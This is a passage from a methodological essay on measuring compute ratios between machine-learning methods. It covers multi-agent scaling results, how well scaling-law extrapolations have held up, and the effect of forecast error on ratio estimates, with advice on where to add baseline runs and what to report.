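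Separate agents can do worse than one agent when nothing checks their results. One team design that Kim and colleagues tested joined the agents' results without comparing them or taking a vote. In relative terms, it scored 35% lower than a single agent on web research and 70% lower on a planning benchmark.

A checker also changes how the baseline should use a larger compute budget. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write programs together with proofs of their correctness, which the software Lean checks. One design was a sequential agent that read Lean's error messages and tried again. The other split each proof into parts and gave them to separate agents. Using GPT-5 on the Clever benchmark, the researchers tested whether extra calls to the model helped more when they continued an attempt or when they ran a second, independent one.

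Two attempts became a better choice than one after about 22 calls for the sequential agent, but only after about 1,200 for the multi-agent design. A single sequential attempt with hundreds of calls would therefore be a poor baseline, because the agent could use those calls better by starting again.

Although its crossover came later, the multi-agent design solved fewer tasks with GPT-5 on the same benchmark. It solved 46.6%, while the sequential agent solved 53.8% with up to 16 attempts of 32 turns each, half as many turns as the multi-agent limits allowed. Claude 4.5 Opus also did better with the sequential agent, while Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better with the multi-agent design. The figures of 22 and 1,200 come from one model on one benchmark, so they are examples of how far two designs can differ, not general limits.

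### Why agent curves are hard to extend

Teams spend their first minutes planning and assigning work, so their curves often start below a single agent's and cross it later. Zarov and colleagues found this on 49 of the long research and engineering tasks in EdgeBench. A single agent led for about the first 0.4 hours, then teams with up to two or four specialists moved ahead, so the ratio in elapsed time went from below one to above one. After 12 hours, these teams led by only 0.7 and 1.3 points, and a team with up to eight specialists finished slightly behind the single agent. A fit to the first 20 minutes would have wrongly favoured the single agent over the two smaller teams.

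Performance can level off or even fall as a team gains agents. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) reported that performance followed an S-shaped curve as teams grew to more than a thousand agents. But *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that scores on college physics questions peaked at two agents for Qwen2.5-72B and four for Llama-3.1-70B, then fell. A rising sigmoid can represent a plateau but not a decline, and measurements taken before the peak don't show that scores will later fall.

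The shape of the curve can also depend on what the added agents do. Samway and colleagues paired a Sol lead with 2, 4, 8 or 16 Luna workers. Adding workers who planned kept improving the score, by 2.2 points in total from 2 workers to 16. Adding workers who wrote or tested code helped up to a team of four. Beyond that, the scores changed by −1.5 and −1.1 points, both within the margin of error. Each additional planner ran the original program and reported new information about it, while additional programmers divided the same plan into smaller pieces. A test of only two and four workers would have shown all three curves rising.

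*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) presents a theory of why some teams improve with size and others don't. Suppose many agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 51% of the time. They vote in groups of three, the groups' answers go into further votes of three, and so on. If their errors are independent and every message arrives intact, one round of voting raises accuracy to about 51.5%. Tripling the number of agents therefore multiplies the small lead over chance by about 1.5. The team is a better use of the budget only if tripling one agent's compute would multiply its lead by less than 1.5.

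Voting adds nothing if the agents all make the same mistakes. If more than one in six messages arrives with its meaning reversed, each round shrinks the lead, and larger teams approach random guessing. Even when adding agents helps, performance eventually levels off. A researcher can't tell which case applies from a few scores for small teams, and needs to measure how often agents fail together and how much information their messages lose. Liu and colleagues tested these boundaries only in simulations that followed the theory's assumptions.

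A slope measured on one kind of task is also a poor predictor for other kinds. Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of nine models, six benchmarks and five designs (a single agent and four kinds of team). On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 63.1% on average, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. On the planning benchmark, where agents craft items in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Many of these tasks take only a few steps in a fixed order, and the teams used their budget to divide up work that one agent could do.

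A regression that predicts scores from the model, the task and measures of coordination suggests that teams stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. This is an average tendency with exceptions. On a benchmark of office tasks, a single agent averaged 62.9%, but agents that discussed the work among themselves reached 66.4%.

In cross-validation, the regression explained only 37% of the variation in scores, although it picked the best design in 87% of the held-out cases. It is therefore more useful for choosing a design than for predicting the size of a gain, and a compute ratio requires the size. Two of the six benchmarks used only 20 tasks per combination, so the standard error of a score near 50% was about 11 points. The experiment covers many designs but tests each at only one budget per model and task, so it doesn't show how a design's score changes with budget, which is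 needed to estimate a ratio.

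## How extrapolations have fared, and which measurements to add

A compute ratio that extends beyond the baseline's largest model is partly a forecast of how larger baseline models would score. Researchers can test such forecasts by fitting a curve to the scores of small or early models and comparing its predictions with the scores of larger or later ones.

Forecasts for two commercial models made the method well known. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It had also predicted GPT-4's success rate on part of the HumanEval programming benchmark from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. In 2024 Meta extrapolated across about four orders of magnitude of compute to forecast its largest Llama 3 model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The forecast was slightly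 too low. These results are encouraging, but companies have little reason to publish failed forecasts.

### Tests on larger models

The 2026 work on tuning by Lourie and colleagues provides a good recent test of extrapolating loss. Their most thorough fit used four model sizes and six amounts of text, with more than 800 combinations of settings at each model size. They tested the fit on models eight times as large as the largest of those four.

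In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters to predict the benchmark accuracy of two larger ones. They first predicted the "task loss", which is low when a model gives the correct answer to a benchmark question a high probability, and then converted it into accuracy with a sigmoid. The 16 small models together took about 1% of the compute of the two large ones.

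*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* fitted accuracy directly to compute. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tested its curves with a single larger run.

| Test | Fitted data | Compute of the largest forecast, relative to the largest fitted run | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues, loss | 24 losses | 64 times | 0.0045 bits per character |
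| Bhagia and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 16 models | about 80 times | 3.8 points |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 16 models | about 200 times | 4.2 points |
| *Revisiting the Scaling Properties*, accuracy | runs from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | up to 6.7 times | below 3 points |
| *How Model Growth*, loss and benchmark score | ladders from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP | 8 times | on the curve (no figure) |

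The averages from Bhagia and colleagues cover eight tasks whose errors varied widely. On four of them, both forecasts were within 2 points. On ARC-Challenge, both were about 17% too low. The errors tended to be largest on tasks where a small model's loss fluctuated most near the end of training. The researchers had excluded two other benchmarks that were especially noisy, so the averages may somewhat understate the error.

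Predicting accuracy from model size and the amount of training text in one step raised the average error above 30 points. The direct fits in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties* were much more accurate, but they extrapolated much less far and left out runs that scored within five points of chance. The choice of formula may also have contributed to the difference.

### Why benchmarks are harder than loss

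Caballero and colleagues forecast loss and scores on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, for held-out models from the Chinchilla study. With their own formula, the typical error was 0.4% for loss and 1.1% for LAMBADA. Loss moves smoothly because every small change in a token's probability affects it, whereas a benchmark score changes only when the model's answer switches between wrong and right.

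Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give the best-known estimate of how often benchmark scores fail to scale predictably. They re-examined 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had tested in 2024 and plotted each score against pretraining loss. They called a task predictable if the points fell close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as exponentiating it. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this criterion. In the others, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or rose suddenly in an S-shaped curve.

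The researchers got the 39% by sorting tasks by the shape of their curves, with no numerical cut-off. They didn't measure how far an extrapolation would have missed, so the figure isn't a success rate for forecasts. They also counted tasks with S-shaped curves as irregular because such curves are hard to extrapolate, although Bhagia and colleagues used a sigmoid successfully on several tasks. The figure also leaves out any error in predicting loss from compute, because the horizontal axis is loss.

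The classification also depends on the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' data but followed a clean trend in data that Magnusson and colleagues published in 2025. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the older data but not in the 2025 data, where the models covered too narrow a range of loss to reveal one.

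One reply is that better metrics remove some of the irregularity. In an example from Bhagia and colleagues, models that have to name the letter of the correct option do no better than guessing until they have several billion parameters, but even small models show steady progress if the researcher instead checks which answer the model gives the highest probability. Lourie and colleagues accept in their 2026 paper that careful metrics help, but say that some irregularity remains. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* likewise describes benchmark extrapolation as difficult even with carefully constructed metrics. A forecast for one answer format also doesn't give the score in another.

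### Forecasting later models

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested forecasts across time instead of compute. They gathered results for thousands of open models that developers had fine-tuned in different ways. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a sigmoid curve of score against pretraining compute that 98% of the models should fall below. The fit therefore penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it.

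They divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted this "capability boundary" to one period and checked it on the next. On four benchmarks, including GPQA, the share of later models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A boundary set far too high would also pass this test, because it would put 100% of later models below it, only two points above the target. A second measure, which penalises boundaries that are too high, was stable on the same four benchmarks. Across all six benchmarks, the sigmoid boundary missed the intended share by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a fixed limit that ignored compute.

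The boundary for difficult mathematics problems kept rising. In a separate fit to model size and release date, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. A ratio measured against the early boundary would have been a poor guide to what the same compute could achieve later.

Zhang and colleagues checked each boundary only at amounts of compute that the earlier models had also covered, so their results support forecasts for later models of similar scale, but not for larger ones. The boundary also follows the most successful recipes at each scale, whereas calculating a compute ratio requires the curve of one baseline recipe.

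### How many points are enough

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) calls five models "a safe bet" for estimating a scaling law. Using more models and larger models usually improved predictions, but one unhelpful group of models could make a forecast worse even when that group included larger models.

In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero and colleagues varied the number of fitted points from 9 to 900. The data came from a small network learning which 4 of 40 binary inputs determine an answer. They report accurate extrapolation from a small number of points but don't give the error for each number of points. In other charts of this task, each point is an average over more than 100 runs. If that is also true here, nine points represent more than 900 runs, and the result is weak evidence of how accurate extrapolation would be from nine single runs with ordinary noise.

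The choice of measurements can matter as much as their number. Jha, Onuţu and colleagues (*Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, 2026) drew two sets of four from the same 14 measurements. One set gave almost the same curve as all 14, and the other gave a clearly different one. They also developed a search that starts with runs that use little compute and gradually moves to larger ones. With 1% of the full experiment's compute, the search produced a curve that predicted losses within about 1.6% of the full experiment's curve, on average, even at 10²⁹ FLOP. Both curves are extrapolations at that scale, and nobody has trained a model with that much compute to check either of them.

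Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing which runs to fit in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, using eight kinds of scaling data and 65 combinations of data and formula. They measured accuracy on large held-out runs with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. Fits to the cheapest half of the available runs averaged 0.32, compared with 0.61 for the most expensive half.

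Their own method averaged 0.79, usually with 10% of the budget. It picks the run that should most reduce uncertainty at the target scale, after allowing for the compute the run needs. Fitting all the runs averaged only about 0.71. Small runs can follow a different trend from large ones, so including more of them can pull the curve away from the target. There were exceptions, such as the data on vocabulary size, where the half of the runs that used the least compute did much better than the half that used the most. The method also starts with two and a half low-compute runs for each free parameter, or about a dozen for the Chinchilla formula, which is more measurements than most compute ratios rely on.

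### A close forecast can give a bad ratio

All these tests measure the error in a predicted loss or score. Calculating a compute ratio means reading the curve in the opposite direction, from score to compute. If the forecast is off by e points and the baseline gains b points per tenfold increase in compute, the compute estimate is off by a factor of 10^(e/b).

| Error in the forecast score | Baseline gains 9 points per order of magnitude | 4 points | 2 points |
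|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 points | 1.7 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 4 points | 2.8 | 10 | 100 |

An average error of 4 points, about what Bhagia and colleagues achieved, is therefore tolerable when the curve is steep but makes the forecast useless when it is flat. The table assumes that the forecast has the right slope, and an error in the slope makes the forecast worse.

Suppose a flat baseline scores 66% at 1,000 units of compute, and a researcher expects it to gain two points with each tenfold increase. The forecast is 68% at 10,000 units and 70% at 100,000. The researcher then trains the 10,000-unit model, and it scores 67%. That one-point error would count as a success in any of the tests above. But if the baseline keeps gaining only one point per tenfold increase, it will need 10 million units to reach 70%, and the estimated ratio for a new method that scores 70% would have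 been 100 times too low.

Loss curves have the same problem. With an exponent of 0.05, a 1% error in the loss above the floor changes the corresponding compute by about 22%.

*Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) fitted power laws with a floor to small models made by two methods, to predict where one would overtake the other. The curves captured the overall trend, but they put the crossover at 13 to 25 times the actual compute. When two curves meet at a shallow angle, a small error in either one moves the crossing a long way.

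### Where to put a fourth run

For a straight-line fit, Lourie and colleagues (2026) give a standard formula for how much each measurement affects a forecast. If the score of model j changes by one point, the forecast at x* changes by

h_j = 1/n + (x* − x̄)(x_j − x̄) / Σ(x_k − x̄)²

where x is the logarithm of compute, x̄ is its average over the n baseline models and the sum runs over all of them. In the running example, the line reaches 70% at about 2,000 units. One extra point for the smallest, middle or largest baseline model changes the forecast there by −0.8, 0.3 or 1.5 points. An error in the largest model's score grows by half on the way to the target, while an error in the middle one shrinks by two thirds.

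The table compares five places for a fourth baseline run, assuming that the new score falls exactly on the existing line. The ratio is then 200 in every row, and only the position of the run affects the interval.

| Fourth run | Expected score | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat at 1 unit | 40.3% | 81 to 670 |
| Repeat at 10 units | 49.3% | 80 to 750 |
| Repeat at 100 units | 58.3% | 95 to 540 |
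| New run at 1,000 units | 67.3% | 115 to 390 |
| New run at 10,000 units | 76.3% | 130 to 320 |

Every choice gives a far narrower interval than the three-point one, which ran from 14 to more than 10¹². Repeating the smallest run achieves most of this narrowing with a thousandth of the compute of the 1,000-unit run, so it is an excellent choice if the baseline really follows a straight line.

Repeating a run, however, tests only the noise. It can't show whether the curve bends beyond 100 units, which is the larger worry when the target is at 2,000. A run near the target tests the curve's shape there, and a run above the target replaces extrapolation with interpolation. If the 10,000-unit model did score 76%, the baseline would have passed 70% somewhere between 100 and 10,000 units, so we would know without fitting a curve that the ratio lies between 10 and 1,000.

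Spacing the models further apart in compute makes the fitted slope more precise. With the same scatter, three models spaced half an order of magnitude apart give a slope with twice the standard error of three models spaced a full order apart. It is generally better to widen the range by adding larger models than smaller ones. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) reports that extrapolations were poor while models were still close to their initial error level, and small models are the hardest to tune.

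Once the compute range is wide enough, repeated training runs are most useful at its two ends, where errors affect the slope most. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* recommends testing a forecast with both repeated seeds and held-out scales. Repeated runs scored on the same benchmark questions show how much results vary because of randomness in training, but not how much they depend on the choice of questions.

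Lourie and colleagues worked out how to divide a tuning budget among several sizes on the same principle. In their example with four sizes, the smallest gets the most runs because each run takes little compute, but the largest gets the most total compute. When a run at each size takes four times as much compute as a run at the size below, the largest size gets about 0.8 times as many runs as the next largest and about 3.2 times as much total compute. They have not yet tested the plan in an experiment.

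### What a score of 67% would add

Suppose the researcher trains the 1,000-unit baseline model and it scores 67%. The slope becomes 8.9 points per order of magnitude, and the ratio becomes about 210, with a 95% interval of about 120 to 430. Allowing for similar noise in the new method's score widens the interval to about 90 to 570.

The improvement comes from a smaller margin of error for the fitted line where it reaches 70%. That margin falls from 17.9 points to 2.4, a factor of about 7.3, which is the product of three changes:

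- A second degree of freedom reduces the t factor from 12.7 to 4.3, which makes the margin 3.0 times smaller.
- The points now cover a wider range, and the line extends only 0.3 orders of magnitude beyond the largest model instead of 1.3. Together with the extra point itself, this makes the margin 1.8 times smaller.
- The estimated scatter falls from 0.82 to 0.59 points because the new score lies close to the line, which makes the margin 1.4 times smaller. This part is mostly luck.

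On a logarithmic scale, the degree of freedom accounts for a little over half of the improvement and the shorter reach for about three tenths. The interval would have been about 58 to 1,600 if only the t factor had changed, and about 34 to 30,000 if only the positions had.

If the noise is instead estimated from the number of questions, the factor is 1.96 for any number of models, so the fourth run narrows the interval only because of the new point's position. With 500 questions, the interval narrows from 46–3,300 to about 85–790.

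The fourth score also helps to choose between the seven curves fitted to the first three. Their forecasts for 1,000 units range from 61.6% to 67.3%, although some of the curves imply a ratio of a few hundred and one implies that no ratio exists. The sigmoid with a ceiling of 65% gives the lowest forecast, more than two standard errors below the new score of 67% on a 500-question benchmark. The power law in error rate without a floor forecasts 64.9%, about one standard error below, so the new score is weak evidence against it.

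With the fourth run included, refitting the line, the 0-to-100% sigmoid and the two power laws without a floor gives ratios of about 210, 240, 300 and 380. Before that run, the same four curves gave ratios from 200 to 760. The choice of curve now changes the ratio by a factor of about two, down from about four.

The direct comparison now offers some evidence for a ratio above 100, but it is weak. The new method scored 70% with 10 units, three points above a baseline that used 1,000. On 500 questions, that lead is only about one standard error, and if the two models were equally good, the new method would still lead by at least that much about 15% of the time. The bound of 10 is still much safer. With about 2,000 questions, the same lead would be roughly two standard errors, so adding questions may be a better use of money than adding another training run.

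### Cheaper ways to close the gap

A 1,000-unit run takes nine times as much compute as the first three baseline runs combined. The researcher could instead train a smaller version of the new method, so that its score falls within the baseline's existing range. If the new method also gains 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute, it would score 52% with 0.1 units. The baseline scores 50% at 10 units and 58% at 100, so it would need between 100 and 1,000 times as much compute to match the new method. On 500 questions, the two-point lead over the 10-unit baseline could easily be chance, which makes the lower limit uncertain, but a curve fitted to the baseline scores would only need to interpolate. The ratio would apply to the new method at 0.1 units and may be different at 10.

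Outsiders usually can't train another baseline model, but they may be able to test an existing one. Zhang and colleagues developed a way to choose which models to test on a limited budget. It favours models that most reduce the average uncertainty of the fitted boundary, and it spreads them across the range of compute. About 20% of the full testing budget was enough to recover almost the same boundaries, and 5% was enough for GPQA and MuSR. To measure a ratio, however, the models tested must still belong to the baseline's family.

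### What to report with a ratio

To let readers repeat the calculation, researchers should report the score and compute of every model, the number of benchmark questions, the source of each compute figure and the curve they used. They should give the gap in points and the baseline's slope next to the ratio. They should also state whether the ratio is for training or inference compute, how much compute the new method used, and how much compute each model used per answer.

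Reports of a ratio's uncertainty should include at least a confidence interval, with its method and degrees of freedom, and the range of ratios from other curves that fit about equally well. If the ratio was obtained by extrapolation, they should also state how many orders of magnitude separate the largest baseline model from the point where the curve reaches the target.

If there are enough models, the researcher should hold out the largest one and report the error in compute as well as in score. In the running example, the held-out baseline model scores 67% at 1,000 units of compute. The line through the first three baseline models reaches that score at about 920 units. The power law in error rate without a floor reaches it at about 2,200, although the two score forecasts differ by only 2.4 points.

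Researchers should report a lower bound instead of a point estimate if any of three conditions holds: the confidence interval has no upper limit, a plausible curve levels off below the new method's score, or the curve has to extend much further than in any successful held-out test of that baseline. With only three baseline models, the running example meets the second and third conditions. Its main result should be "above 10", with the 200 given only as what a straight line would imply. After the fourth run, a point estimate is defensible. A straight line gives about 210, with a 95% interval of 120 to 430, and the other three refitted curves give up to 380.

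When a larger baseline model beats the new method and no smaller one gives a lower bound, the right result is an upper bound on the ratio. If the baseline scores zero at every size, there is no ratio to report, and the paper should give only the scores and the compute used.
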